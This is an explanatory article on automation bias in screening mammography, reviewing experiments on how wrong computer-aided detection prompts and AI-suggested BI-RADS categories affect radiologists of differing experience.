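# Wrong Computer Advice in Mammography and Its Effect on Radiologists of Different Experience

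## How mammograms are read and how software advises the reader

Screening mammography is the regular X-ray examination of women who have no symptoms of breast cancer, to find tumours while they are still small. A specialist reader, usually a radiologist, studies the images and decides whether the woman needs further tests or can wait for her next routine appointment. Since 1998 readers have been able to consult software that points out suspicious areas. The software makes mistakes, and readers who rely on it sometimes make errors that they would not have made with the images alone. Since the early 2000s researchers have been measuring how often this happens, and whether long experience or a better display of the advice makes these errors less likely.

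### What the reader looks for

A mammogram shows the breast as a two-dimensional image in which fat looks dark and glandular tissue looks white. Tumours also look white, which is the main reason mammograms are hard to read. Screening normally includes two views of each breast so that the reader can check whether a shape seen in one view also appears in the other.

The American College of Radiology's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) lists the findings that may appear on a mammogram. A mass is a solid-looking shape with an outward-curving contour. A smooth, sharp edge is fairly reassuring, but lines radiating from the mass (a "spiculated" margin) are a classic sign of cancer. Calcifications are specks of calcium. Large, round or rim-shaped ones are typically harmless, but very fine specks in a line or a branching pattern are suspicious. An architectural distortion is a disturbance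 in the tissue pattern with no definite mass. An asymmetry is a white patch seen on only one view, and it is often just overlapping normal structures. Mammograms of dense breasts, which have a lot of glandular tissue, are harder to read, and the denser the breast, the larger the lesion it can hide, according to the American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS Atlas* (2013).

The reader compares the left breast with the right and new images with old ones, then decides whether to recall the woman for more images and perhaps an ultrasound or biopsy. Most recalled women turn out not to have cancer.

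Cancers are rare in screening. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026) gives 19,291 cancers among 2.15 million women screened in 2024/25, or 9.0 per 1,000. The rate is low because programmes invite women by age rather than symptoms, and because earlier rounds have already found many of the cancers. The English programme's guidance for image reading, *Breast screening* (2024), requires each reader to read at least 4,000 screening examinations a year. At the English rate, a reader who did only the minimum would see images from about 36 women with a detected cancer each year.

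Readers' sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom they recall, and their specificity is the share of women without cancer whom they do not recall. Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 68 have cancer. The readers recall 50 of the 68, so sensitivity is 50/68, or about 74%. They also recall 149 of the 9,932 women without cancer and do not recall the other 9,783, so specificity is 9,783/9,932, or 98.5%. The example is made up, but its proportions are close to those for ordinary double reading in a large Swedish trial that Sánchez summarises in *Augmentation or erosion* (2026). The 18 missed cancers will later be recorded as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one. Not every interval cancer was visible on the screening images.

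Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because a reader who recalled nobody would be right about 99.3% of these women but would find no cancers. Sensitivity alone is also a poor measure, since any reader can raise it by recalling more women. Recall practice differs a good deal between countries. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives recall rates of roughly 10–12% in the United States, against targets of about 3–7% in organised European programmes.

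### One reader or two

In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each examination. The European standard is two readers, with a third if they disagree, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. England requires double reading, and the guidance advises services to pair inexperienced readers with experienced ones where possible. If the two readers disagree, a third reader or a small panel decides, which is called arbitration.

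Adding a second reader finds more cancers but also recalls more women. In a Dutch region where the second reader did not know the first reader's opinion, detection rose from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 screens and recall from 3.0% to 3.6%, according to *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*. Arbitration then removes some of these recalls. In an analysis of 805,206 women in the United Kingdom, reported by the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, first readers recalled 4.76% of the women and the two readers together recalled 6.19%, which arbitration reduced to 4.08%. An arbitrator who sees only the women flagged by one of the readers cannot catch a cancer that both missed.

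Screening services in England can choose whether to hide the first reader's opinion from the second. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* compared second readers who could see the first decision with others who could not, and concluded that some of those who could see it seemed to copy it, particularly when it was a decision to recall. Readers therefore defer to an earlier opinion even when it comes from a colleague rather than from software.

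### The BI-RADS categories

Many radiologists record their judgements on the BI-RADS scale (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System), and many of the experiments on wrong advice use it too. Most of its categories pair a likelihood of cancer with a next step for the patient.

| Category | Meaning | Likelihood of cancer | What happens to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete | None given | She returns for more images, or the reader sends for earlier ones |
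| 1 | Negative | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 2 | Benign finding | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | Above 0%, up to 2% | Follow-up imaging, usually after six months |
| 4 | Suspicious | Above 2%, below 95% (4A up to 10%, 4B up to 50%, 4C higher) | Biopsy |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more | Biopsy |
| 6 | Cancer already proven by biopsy | None given | Treatment and follow-up |

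A screening examination should normally end in category 0, 1 or 2. The American College of Radiology advises against category 3 at this stage because readers who assigned it from the screening images alone sent many women to needless follow-up and delayed the diagnosis of a small number of cancers. It also discourages categories 4 and 5 because they muddle the later audit of results.

When a study asks readers to use the full scale and counts correct answers, some wrong answers would not change the patient's care. Categories 1 and 2 both lead to routine screening, and 4 and 5 both lead to biopsy. But a reader who chooses 2 instead of 4 sends a woman with a suspicious finding home. The percentage of correct categories therefore does not measure sensitivity, and a drop in it does not translate directly into missed cancers.

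### Forms of advice, and when the reader sees them

Computer-aided detection (CAD), the software of the 1990s and 2000s, places marks, or prompts, on areas that might contain cancer and leaves the interpretation to the reader. *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues on the risks and benefits of CAD, describes the intended routine. The reader interprets the mammogram as usual, then switches on the prompts, checks for anything overlooked, and revises the first assessment if that seems right.

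Newer AI software uses deep learning, which means it learns what cancer looks like from large collections of images. Besides placing marks, it can score a region or the whole examination. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software in MASAI, the Swedish trial mentioned above, scored each examination from 1 to 10. The score was also used for triage before anyone looked at the images. Examinations with a score up to 9 went to one reader, and those with a 10 went to two. The readers looked at the images first without marks and then with them.

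Software can also suggest a BI-RADS category. This is stronger advice than a mark because choosing the category is the reader's own task. If the suggestion appears beside the images during the first look, the reader never forms an independent opinion to compare with it.

Withholding the advice until after the first look should help, and the labelling of one early CAD product also warned users not to dismiss a finding just because the device had failed to mark it. If readers followed that warning, prompts could only add recalls, and a missing prompt could do no harm. Alberdi and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice, citing observations of readers who took the absence of a prompt as a reason not to recall. They also conjecture that a reader who knows that prompts are coming may lean towards "no recall" on a doubtful case in the first look, expecting the software to catch it. If no prompt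 then appears, the woman is not recalled, even though the reader has followed the warning and changed no decision.

A radiologist can reasonably treat a missing prompt as evidence against cancer. Early CAD marked many healthy areas, about two per case in one study. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that a tool marks 90% of examinations with cancer and 70% of those without, and that 7 women in 1,000 have cancer. A mark then raises the chance of cancer only from 0.7% to 0.9%, while a clean image lowers it to about 0.23%. The absence of marks is therefore more informative than their presence, and a reader with long experience of the tool may well have learned this. But it is misleading in the 10% of examinations with cancer that the tool leaves unmarked.

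### Automation bias, omission, commission and anchoring

Wrong advice is software output that disagrees with the established truth about a case. False-negative advice fails to flag a cancer, and false-positive advice flags a finding as suspicious when there is no cancer. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, including what one has seen. For example, a radiologist might notice a spiculated mass but dismiss it because the software rated the breast as normal.

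Researchers usually divide the resulting mistakes into omission errors and commission errors. In an omission error, a person misses something because the software did not flag it. Conti and colleagues give the example of a radiologist in a busy session who sees that the software has found nothing, signs the report as negative without a close look, and misses a small spiculated mass. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice from the software, for example by recalling a healthy woman because the software put a prompt on a harmless spot.

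Anchoring means staying too close to the first answer one sees. In another of their examples, the software highlights a lesion but gives it a low score. The radiologist, who had been uneasy about faint spiculations, settles on "likely benign", and a later biopsy shows an invasive cancer. This case could also be called automation bias, since the terms overlap. Omission and commission are kinds of mistake, whereas anchoring is an explanation of the reader's thinking, which a count of mistakes cannot establish by itself. Some studies also use "anchoring" in nearly the opposite sense, for a reader who revises a correct first reading towards wrong advice.

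The terms "omission" and "commission" come from aviation research. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used them to classify the mistakes airline pilots made in simulated flights when automated aids sometimes failed. Later experiments found the same pattern in students.

### Why the unaided control matters

One of those student experiments shows how to measure the harm. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka had 80 undergraduates monitor gauges and a map on a simulated flight display. Half had an automated aid that announced events as they occurred, and were told beforehand that it was not fully reliable. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. Over all 100 events, the aided group still did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. An aid can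 improve the total while causing particular errors, and only comparing both groups on the same events shows that the aid caused them.

The equivalent in mammography is to take the cases on which the advice is wrong and have readers judge them both with and without the advice. Comparing readers' results on cases with wrong advice to their results on cases with right advice is simpler but weaker, because the two sets of cases may differ in difficulty. Alberdi and colleagues found such a difference with CAD, which tended to mark the cancers that readers would have recalled anyway and to fail on those that readers also missed unaided.

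A worked example shows how far this can mislead. Suppose that readers without software miss 20% of the cancers that the software marks and 45% of those it fails to mark. With the software on, they miss 10% and 55%. The simple comparison gives a gap of 45 percentage points (55 minus 10), which looks like enormous damage. The gap breaks down as follows:

45 = (55 − 45) + (45 − 20) + (20 − 10)

Of the 45-point difference, 10 points are harm from the missing marks, 25 arise because the unmarked cancers were harder to detect to begin with, and 10 are the benefit of correct marks on the other cases. Separating these three effects requires the unaided readings.

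Experimenters who invent the advice can show the same case with right advice to some readers and wrong advice to others, so that differences in case difficulty don't affect the comparison. But the gap between the two groups includes both the harm of wrong advice and the benefit of right advice, so it overstates how much worse readers do with wrong advice than with no software.

To measure the effect of false-positive advice, the control must also include healthy cases. Skitka's unaided students could not make commission errors because they had no false instruction to obey. Mammogram readers, however, recall some healthy women even without software, so researchers must subtract those recalls before attributing the rest to prompts. Specificity also helps in interpreting a fall in sensitivity. If readers miss more cancers with the software but also recall fewer healthy women, they may simply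 have become more reluctant to recall anyone.

The unaided control also has weaknesses. If the same readers see each case twice, they may remember it, so researchers leave weeks between the sessions or vary the order. If different readers supply the unaided results, the two groups may differ in skill. Counting recalls can also hide mistakes. If a reader recalls a woman who has cancer because of a prompt on the wrong spot, the recall still counts as a success.

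## Experiments with early detection software that failed to mark cancers

A large British trial of early CAD found that it made readers neither better nor worse on average. The trial used a commercial product, the R2 ImageChecker, to test whether less qualified readers, especially radiographers, could replace a radiologist as second reader with the software's help. Thirty radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians from five English screening centres took part between January 2001 and July 2002 (Taylor, Champness and colleagues, 2005, *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*).

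The trial was a reader study, in which several readers judge the same cases, whose correct diagnosis is already known. It used 180 cases, 60 of them with cancer. Screening had found 40 of the cancers, and the other 20 were interval cancers that readers had missed at screening. Everyone read every case twice, once with the software and once without, at least a week apart and in random order. In the sessions with the software, readers had the usual films on a viewer and a paper printout showing the software's prompts, and were told to look at the films in the normal way first. The trial found no significant difference in sensitivity or specificity between readings with and without the software.

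Taylor and colleagues then built a set of 120 cases to favour the software. Each of its 44 cancers had previously been missed by a reader, and the researchers preferred cancers that the software marked. Among 35 readers, sensitivity rose from 78% to 81% and specificity from 86% to 87%, but neither change was statistically significant.

### What the average concealed

One explanation is that readers ignored the prompts, perhaps because so many were false. Another is that the prompts helped on some cases and did about as much harm on others. The overall average doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it combines cancers that the software marked with cancers that it missed.

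For *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) obtained the trial's raw data and separated the cases by whether the software had been right. They considered that the software had missed a cancer if it put no prompt on it, even if it put prompts elsewhere on the image. A reader made an error by failing to recall a woman with cancer or by recalling a healthy one.

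| Cases in the UK trial | Reader errors without CAD | Reader errors with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that the software marked | 14.0% | 12.4% |
| Cancers that the software missed | 57.1% | 59.4% |
| Healthy cases with no prompts | 15.5% | 9.7% |
| Healthy cases with at least one prompt | 18.9% | 20.0% |

Readers did slightly better when the software was right and slightly worse when it was wrong. Only the drop in false recalls of healthy women whose mammograms had no prompts was significant on its own. This is an odd benefit for software meant to draw attention to cancers, and it suggests that readers took the absence of prompts as reassurance.

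The researchers also looked at just the pairs of readings in which a reader was right once and wrong once. For cancers that the software had missed, the wrong reading was the one with CAD 89 times and the one without it 73 times. For cancers that it had marked, the wrong reading was the one with CAD 113 times and the one without it 147 times. The difference between the two sets of counts was significant (p = 0.027), but the test treats the decisions as independent. They all came from the same 50 readers and 60 cancers, so the real uncertainty is larger. Readers also often change their minds without any help from software, and 89 to 73 is close to an even split. The trial therefore gives fairly good evidence that readers responded to the prompts, but only weak evidence of how much harm a missing prompt did.

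The readers obtained little of the software's possible benefit. They missed 24.7% of the cancers without the software and 24.2% with it. If they had recalled every cancer that the software marked, and had kept all their correct unaided recalls, they would have missed 14.3%. They looked at many correct prompts and dismissed them.

### An experiment with twenty missed cancers

The software had missed only about 16 cancers in the trial, too few to estimate well what readers do when it fails. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, therefore assembled an enriched test set, one with far more cancers or software errors than occur in practice. The maker of the ImageChecker supplied 60 cases from its own collection, 30 of them with cancer. The software marked 10 of the cancers correctly, placed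 prompts only in the wrong areas on 11, and placed no prompts on the other nine.

Twenty readers who had taken part in the trial read the set once, always with CAD. The researchers wanted them to see it as a continuation of the trial, so they used the same number of cases and only slightly more cancers. They also did not tell the readers that the software would now miss two cancers in three instead of about one in three. Some readers don't seem to have noticed. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its prompts more useful than before because there were fewer distracting ones.

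These readers recalled only 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% for readers using CAD in the trial. The researchers had not planned a comparison with unaided reading, but the result surprised them. To find out whether the software's failures had misled the readers or the cases were unusually hard, they recruited 19 other readers to judge the same 60 cases without the software. This second group recalled 68% of the cancers, which is also below the usual level, so the cases were hard, but it is still 16 percentage points more than the first group recalled.

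Some of the cancers may have been impossible to see. Six senior readers from the unaided group re-examined the 30 cancers, knowing where each one was, and rated how hard each was to detect. The researchers used these ratings to exclude six cancers as probably invisible on a mammogram. The software had placed no prompts for four of these and had put prompts in the wrong place for the other two. The table shows the share of cancers recalled before and after this exclusion.

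| Software output | All 30 cancers: with CAD | All 30 cancers: unaided | 24 visible cancers: with CAD | 24 visible cancers: unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt on the cancer | 81% (10 cancers) | 90% | 81% (10 cancers) | 90% |
| Prompts only elsewhere | 53% (11 cancers) | 66% | 55% (9 cancers) | 67% |
| No prompts | 21% (9 cancers) | 46% | 33% (5 cancers) | 54% |
| All cancers | 52% | 68% | 61% | 73% |

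The differences on cancers without prompts and on cancers with misplaced prompts were statistically significant both before and after the exclusion, but the difference on correctly marked cancers was not.

The gap between 21% and 46% is partly due to the invisible cancers, and the fairer comparison, 33% against 54%, is based on only five women's images. Some of the unaided readers' correct recalls are also doubtful. Senior readers considered two of the cancers almost undetectable. Nobody in the CAD group recalled either, but six unaided readers recalled one and four recalled the other. If those cancers really were invisible, the unaided readers must have been reacting to something else in the image, yet their recalls still count as correct.

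### How far the software explains the gap

Readers were not randomly assigned to the two groups, because the researchers added the unaided group later. The CAD group had 12 radiologists, seven radiographers and one breast clinician. The unaided group had six radiologists, seven radiographers and six clinicians. This imbalance is unlikely to explain the result, since the CAD group did worse despite having more radiologists, and Taylor and colleagues had found no significant difference between the professions in the trial. But the two groups could have differed in individual skill or in how readily they recalled women.

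The results on cancers with correct prompts give some reason to suspect that the unaided readers were better in general. If the groups were equally good, the readers with CAD should have done at least as well on these ten cancers, but they recalled 81% of them and the unaided readers recalled 90%. Odds are better than percentage points for comparing gaps at different levels of difficulty. The unaided readers' odds of recalling a correctly marked cancer were about 2.1 times those of the CAD group. The ratio was 1.7 for cancers with misplaced prompts and 3.2 for cancers with no prompts, or 2.4 excluding the invisible cancers. A general difference between the groups, of the size seen where the software was right, could therefore account for all of the gap on misplaced prompts and most of the gap on the five visible cancers without prompts.

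That is the least favourable reading. The difference on correctly marked cancers could be due to chance or to the software, since readers who see many false prompts may get into the habit of dismissing all prompts. Still, the experiment alone cannot establish a loss of 25 points, or even 21.

There is also the question of caution. The readers with CAD sent more healthy women home, with a specificity of 90% against 86%. The difference was not significant overall, though it was for healthy cases without prompts. Part of the gap may therefore be simple reluctance to recall anyone, and the standard signal-detection model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. It assumes that readers' suspicion follows one bell curve for cancers and another of the same width for healthy cases, so that a change in caution alone leaves the following sum unchanged, where z turns a proportion into a position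 on the bell curve:

z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)

For the unaided readers, the z-scores for sensitivity (68%) and specificity (86%) add up to about 0.47 + 1.08 = 1.55. If they had become cautious enough to reach a specificity of 90% (z = 1.28) with the same sum, their z-score for sensitivity would have been 0.27, or a sensitivity of about 60%. Greater caution could therefore explain roughly half of the drop from 68% to 52%. On the 24 visible cancers, it would lower the unaided readers' sensitivity from 73% to 66%, more than half of the way to the CAD group's 61%.

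The software may still be responsible, because it may have made the readers less willing to recall women. If they took an image without prompts to be normal, they would recall fewer women both with and without cancer. But part of the drop in detected cancers came with fewer false alarms, so the readers may not have become much worse at telling cancers from normal tissue.

Alberdi and colleagues pointed out that an unrealistic proportion of cancers can change how people read mammograms. This cannot easily explain the difference between the two groups, since both saw the same cases. But it does make the size of the difference a limited guide to ordinary screening, as does the readers' past experience of the software, which had led them to expect far fewer failures than they encountered.

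### The same readers with and without prompts

Two other experiments avoid the problem of unequal groups, because in both of them the same radiologists read the same images under different conditions.

Stephen Taplin and colleagues ran one such experiment at Group Health Cooperative, a health system in Seattle, and published it in 2006. Medical Xpress' *Technology can't replace doctors' judgment in reading mammograms* (2006) reports that they drew their cases at random from more than 56,000 screening examinations from 1996 to 1998, whereas earlier studies of computer-aided detection (CAD) had selected visible cancers. According to Patient Care Online's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer*, the set held 341 examinations: 114 from women who stayed free of cancer for two years, 114 from women diagnosed within a year, and 113 from women diagnosed in the year after that.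 Nineteen radiologists read all of them with and without CAD, six months apart.

Overall sensitivity was again about the same with and without the software. For cancers diagnosed within a year, it was 63.2% without the software and 62% with it, while specificity rose from 72% to 75%. The researchers also divided the visible lesions by whether the software had marked them. Sensitivity hardly changed for marked lesions, from 82.7% to 83.1%, but fell from 37.4% to 30.1% for unmarked ones. Cancers diagnosed later showed a similar pattern, and in both groups the change in sensitivity differed significantly between marked and unmarked lesions.

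This experiment is better evidence of harm than the 2004 one, though it found less harm. A difference between groups cannot explain the result, and six months is long enough for most memories of the images to fade. The fall of 7.3 points means that the radiologists missed about one in five of the unmarked cancers that they would have recalled alone. As in the British experiment, a general reluctance to recall anything without a mark may explain part of the fall, since false recalls also went down. Taplin thought that the radiologists "may have been deferring to CAD", and his team recommended training them on the lesions that the software tended to miss, namely masses, asymmetries and architectural distortions.

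The other experiment varied the quality of the software. In *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments* (Zheng and colleagues, 2001), seven radiologists read 209 digitised mammograms from 120 patients, containing 57 masses and 38 clusters of calcifications. They read the images under five conditions, one of which had no prompts. In the other four, the prompts marked either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities, with either 0.5 or 2.0 false prompts per image.

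The radiologists did significantly better with the best prompts (90% and 0.5) than with none. As the prompts got worse, the radiologists performed worse and missed more abnormalities in unprompted areas. False prompts affected the detection of masses more than missing prompts did, and the reverse was true for calcifications. All seven readers showed the same trends. Because the images and readers stayed the same, these differences come from the prompts. But seven readers is a small sample, and each saw the same images up to five times.

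On cancers that the software failed to mark, sensitivity was lower with CAD by about 2 percentage points in the UK trial, about 7 in Seattle, and between 12 and 25 in the British experiment with separate groups. The definitions differ somewhat, and the UK trial had few cancers without any prompts. Even so, the largest estimates come from the design with the weakest control, so they are a poor guide to the typical effect of a missing prompt.

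Some studies have no unaided control, and their figures can appear to show a much larger effect. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) examined how eight experienced readers, all using CAD, had handled 315 women who had cancer or later developed it. The readers recalled 82% of the women whose cancer had a prompt on it and 15% of the others. Most of that gap probably reflects how visible the cancers were, since the software marked 80 of the 85 cancers that readers had originally found but only 17% of those discovered later.

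Gilbert and colleagues concluded from the same figures that missing prompts had not misled the readers, because they recalled 29 women despite the lack of a correct prompt. Those recalls show only that the readers did not always defer to the software. Nobody in the study read those images unaided, so it is unknown how many more women the readers would have recalled without the software.

### Searching less, or thinking again

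A missing prompt might lead a reader to miss a cancer in two ways. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that a reader who sees no prompts may assume the images are probably normal, search them less thoroughly, and never notice the tumour. Or the reader may notice something ambiguous, see that the software has not marked it, and decide that it is harmless. She is then using the software to judge what a lesion is, although its makers designed it only to help find lesions.

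Making readers search the whole image before they see any prompts should help keep them from cutting the search short, but it does not help a reader who finds the lesion and then dismisses it because the software did not mark it.

Observation supports the second mechanism. For about a month in total, researchers watched and filmed readers using CAD, both in trial sessions and in everyday screening, and asked them to think aloud. Alberdi and colleagues report that some readers took the absence of a prompt as a reason not to recall. Conversely, one reader decided to recall because of a prompt for dense breast tissue that she would otherwise "probably let … go". Readers also formed expectations about what the software would and would not mark, and often predicted a prompt before they saw it. The researchers considered reduced attention plausible but found no evidence of it in the trial or in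 their follow-up experiment, neither of which could record where people looked. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports a recent eye-tracking study with modern AI in which false suggestions, but not true ones, altered readers' visual search.

### Looking at lesions instead of cases

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, used the paper forms from the UK trial to find out how often readers recalled a woman with cancer for the wrong reason. Readers had marked the position of each suspicious feature on these forms and graded it from 1 to 5. The researchers traced the software's prompts and an expert's outline of each cancer onto transparent sheets, laid these over the forms, and recorded which marks coincided. They analysed the 45 cancers that at least one reader had failed to recall. An earlier re-analysis of the same trial, which used only the recall decisions, had suggested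 that CAD helped weaker readers on easier cancers and hurt the best readers on hard ones.

In about 13.5% of the recalls, the reader did not identify the cancer as suspicious and recalled the woman for something else. There were 196 of these recalls with CAD and 196 without it, but only 78 involved the same reader and case both times. Further tests might still find the cancer, or they might clear the harmless spot and leave the cancer undetected. Sensitivity by case therefore overstates how often readers identified the cancer.

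The 45 cases contained 82 separate cancerous features. The software had put a correct prompt on 48 and had missed or mislabelled the other 34. When readers used CAD, they were 2.0 percentage points more likely to rate a correctly prompted feature as suspicious and 3.7 points less likely to do so for the other features. Weighting each effect by the number of features gives the average:

(48 × 2.0 − 34 × 3.7) / 82 ≈ −0.4 points

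This is the overall effect that the researchers measured, and it does not differ significantly from zero. The calculation shows why the average depends so much on the choice of cases. The same readers and the same two effects would produce a benefit in a set where the software marked nearly every cancer, and harm in a set like the one from 2004, where it missed two cancers in three.

Other null results may also reflect effects that cancel out. Health Imaging reported later experiments on digital mammograms in which two groups of 14 and 15 radiologists each read 300 cases with and without one of two commercial CAD systems. Their average score was 0.71 without CAD and 0.72 with either system, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Without a breakdown by whether the software was right, these figures are as consistent with effects that cancel out as with no effect.

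The lesion data don't settle whether readers failed to notice tumours or noticed them and judged them harmless. For features without a correct prompt, CAD lowered the chance of any mark by 4.7 points and the chance of a suspicious grade by 3.7. This would suggest a failure to notice if readers gave low grades to the lesions they dismissed. But the instructions asked them to mark only what they thought indicated cancer or needed further investigation, so a reader who dismissed a lesion could properly have left the form blank.

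False prompts had a clearer effect. Readers were 12.3 points more likely to mark a harmless area when they could see a prompt on it, and 4.9 points more likely to rate it as suspicious. True prompts raised both figures by 2.8 points. This shows that a prompt could change readers' opinion of a feature as well as draw their eyes to it. But all of these women had cancer, so the result doesn't show how many healthy women readers would recall because of false prompts.

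People disagree about whether that is a misuse of the software. When Alberdi presented the work at a conference in Barcelona, he said that CAD was meant to get readers to look at a feature, not to suggest that it might be cancer. A radiologist in the audience who used CAD regularly objected that raising suspicion "is exactly what CAD is for", according to AuntMinnieEurope.

### When trusting a missing prompt is reasonable

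Given how many healthy areas early CAD marked, Alberdi and colleagues accept that if a prompt can reasonably raise a reader's suspicion, its absence can reasonably lower it. In one study cited in the review *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, radiologists rejected 97.4% of the software's marks. Readers may find it psychologically impossible to give an absent prompt no weight. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that it might be better to teach them a procedure that gives the absence roughly the right weight.

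How much reassurance a mammogram without prompts should give depends on the kind of cancer. In the study by Gilbert and colleagues, the software placed no prompts on 36% of the healthy cases. It failed to mark the tumour in only five (6%) of the 85 cancers that the original screening had found. For cancers of that kind, a mammogram without prompts is strong reassurance, because it is at least six times as common in healthy women as in women with such a cancer. But among all the women who had cancer or developed it later, 35% had no prompts, almost the same share as among healthy women. Many of the later tumours would have been invisible or not yet present, so no software could have marked them. For those that were faintly visible, the absence of prompts may have given very little reassurance.

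In the UK trial, too, the software and the readers tended to fail on the same cases. Readers who learn from everyday experience that unmarked images are nearly always normal are right, but the cancers they learn it from are mostly ones they would have found by themselves. The absence of a prompt is less reliable than their experience suggests when they are looking at a doubtful shadow in a dense breast, where a second opinion would be most useful.

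## Experiments with deliberately wrong suggestions

With real software, the harm done by wrong advice is hard to separate from the difficulty of the case. An experimenter who invents the advice can choose which cases it gets wrong and how often. However, the invented errors may be unlike those of real software.

### Twelve wrong categories

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues reported the best-known experiment of this kind in mammography in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (*Radiology*, 2023). Twenty-seven radiologists each gave a BI-RADS category to 50 mammograms using what they believed was a newly developed AI product, but the researchers had chosen every category it suggested. The program looked like a working system, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, which owns the journal. When the reader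 loaded a mammogram, the program appeared to evaluate it, then showed its result with a heatmap, a coloured overlay that the reader could switch off.

The first 10 mammograms came with the correct category, so that readers would learn to trust the program. Of the next 40, 28 came with the correct category and 12 with a wrong one.

The researchers divided the readers into three groups by experience. The table below includes the average number of years each group had worked in radiology, taken from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023). Their experience of mammography was shorter, averaging five months, 13 months and almost 11 years according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. The patient website Breastcancer.org, in *Incorrect AI Advice May Affect Accuracy of Mammogram Readings* (2023),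 gives zero to two months for the least experienced group, who were beginners at reading mammograms by either account.

| Group | Readers | Average years in radiology | Correct category with right advice | Correct category with wrong advice | The last figure as cases out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 2.8 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 2.4 |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 5.4 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 3.0 |
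| Very experienced | 5 | 15.2 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 5.5 |

If they had been as accurate as they were with right advice, readers in all three groups would have rated just under 10 of the 12 cases correctly. With wrong advice, the inexperienced group rated between two and three correctly, and the very experienced group between five and six. The drop was statistically significant in every group. It was also large compared with the differences between readers, as the standard deviation under wrong advice was 14.0 percentage points in the inexperienced group and 9.1 in the very experienced group.

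The percentages suggest that one of the 12 cases was left out of the scoring. The five very experienced readers would have given 60 ratings on 12 cases, and no whole number of correct answers out of 60 comes to 45.5%. But 25 out of 55 does, and the other two groups' percentages also fit 11 cases per reader (24 and 30 correct out of 121). This makes little difference to the result, but the figure for very experienced readers probably rests on only 55 ratings.

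### Which way the readers leaned

Dratsch and colleagues also calculated a "degree of bias", which measures how strongly readers' ratings leaned towards the suggested category. The percentage of correct answers can't show this. If the true category is 2 and the program suggests 5, a reader who answers 3 and one who answers 5 are both wrong, but only the second has fully adopted the suggestion.

When the suggested category was too high, the average degree of bias was 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for very experienced ones. These scores can be used to compare the groups, but not to estimate numbers of patients. The inexperienced group differed significantly from both of the others, though the difference from the moderately experienced group was only just significant (p = 0.044). A category that is too high pushes the reader towards extra follow-up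 or a biopsy, so this finding is about false alarms and does not show that inexperienced readers are more likely to miss a cancer because of wrong advice.

The beginners rated the program's accuracy at a median of 9 out of 10 and their own skill at BI-RADS assessment at a median of 2, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The other two groups were more confident in their own ratings. The researchers suggest that low confidence may make inexperienced readers more likely to follow wrong advice, but the experiment can't establish this, because the least confident readers were also the least skilled. The program was wrong in 12 of its 50 suggestions, and the score of 9 suggests that many beginners didn't notice how often this happened. Some readers in the British experiment of 2004 made the same mistake.

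Both inexperienced and experienced readers also got faster as the session went on. They may have been getting used to the program or looking less carefully because they trusted it.

### How much of the fall is harm

The drop from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers reflects both the harm of wrong advice and the benefit of right advice. The experiment can't separate the two because nobody rated the mammograms without the program, a limitation Dratsch and colleagues acknowledge.

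That benefit was probably large for the beginners. When the advice was right, people with a few months of mammography experience scored within three points of those with more than ten years. Unless the cases were very easy, many of the beginners' correct answers must have come from the program.

A crude model gives some idea of how the gap might divide. Suppose that a reader adopts the suggested category in a fraction f of cases, whether or not it is right, and otherwise relies on her own judgement, which is correct in a fraction a of cases. Then:

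correct with right advice = f + (1 − f) × a

correct with wrong advice = (1 − f) × a

The difference between the two lines is f, and dividing the second by (1 − f) gives a. The published percentages lead to these estimates:

| Group | Suggestions adopted (f) | Accuracy alone (a) | Gain from right advice | Loss from wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 60% | 49% | 30 points | 30 points |
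| Moderately experienced | 57% | 57% | 24 points | 32 points |
| Very experienced | 37% | 72% | 10 points | 27 points |

The model assumes that the cases with right and wrong advice were equally hard, and that readers were no better at rejecting wrong suggestions than right ones. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. But the model shows that wrong advice could have led all three groups to lose about the same number of correct answers, which the published figures seem at first to rule out. The very experienced readers followed the program less often, but they had more correct judgements of their own to give up. Most of the apparent advantage of experience would then come from how well each group could read mammograms without the program.

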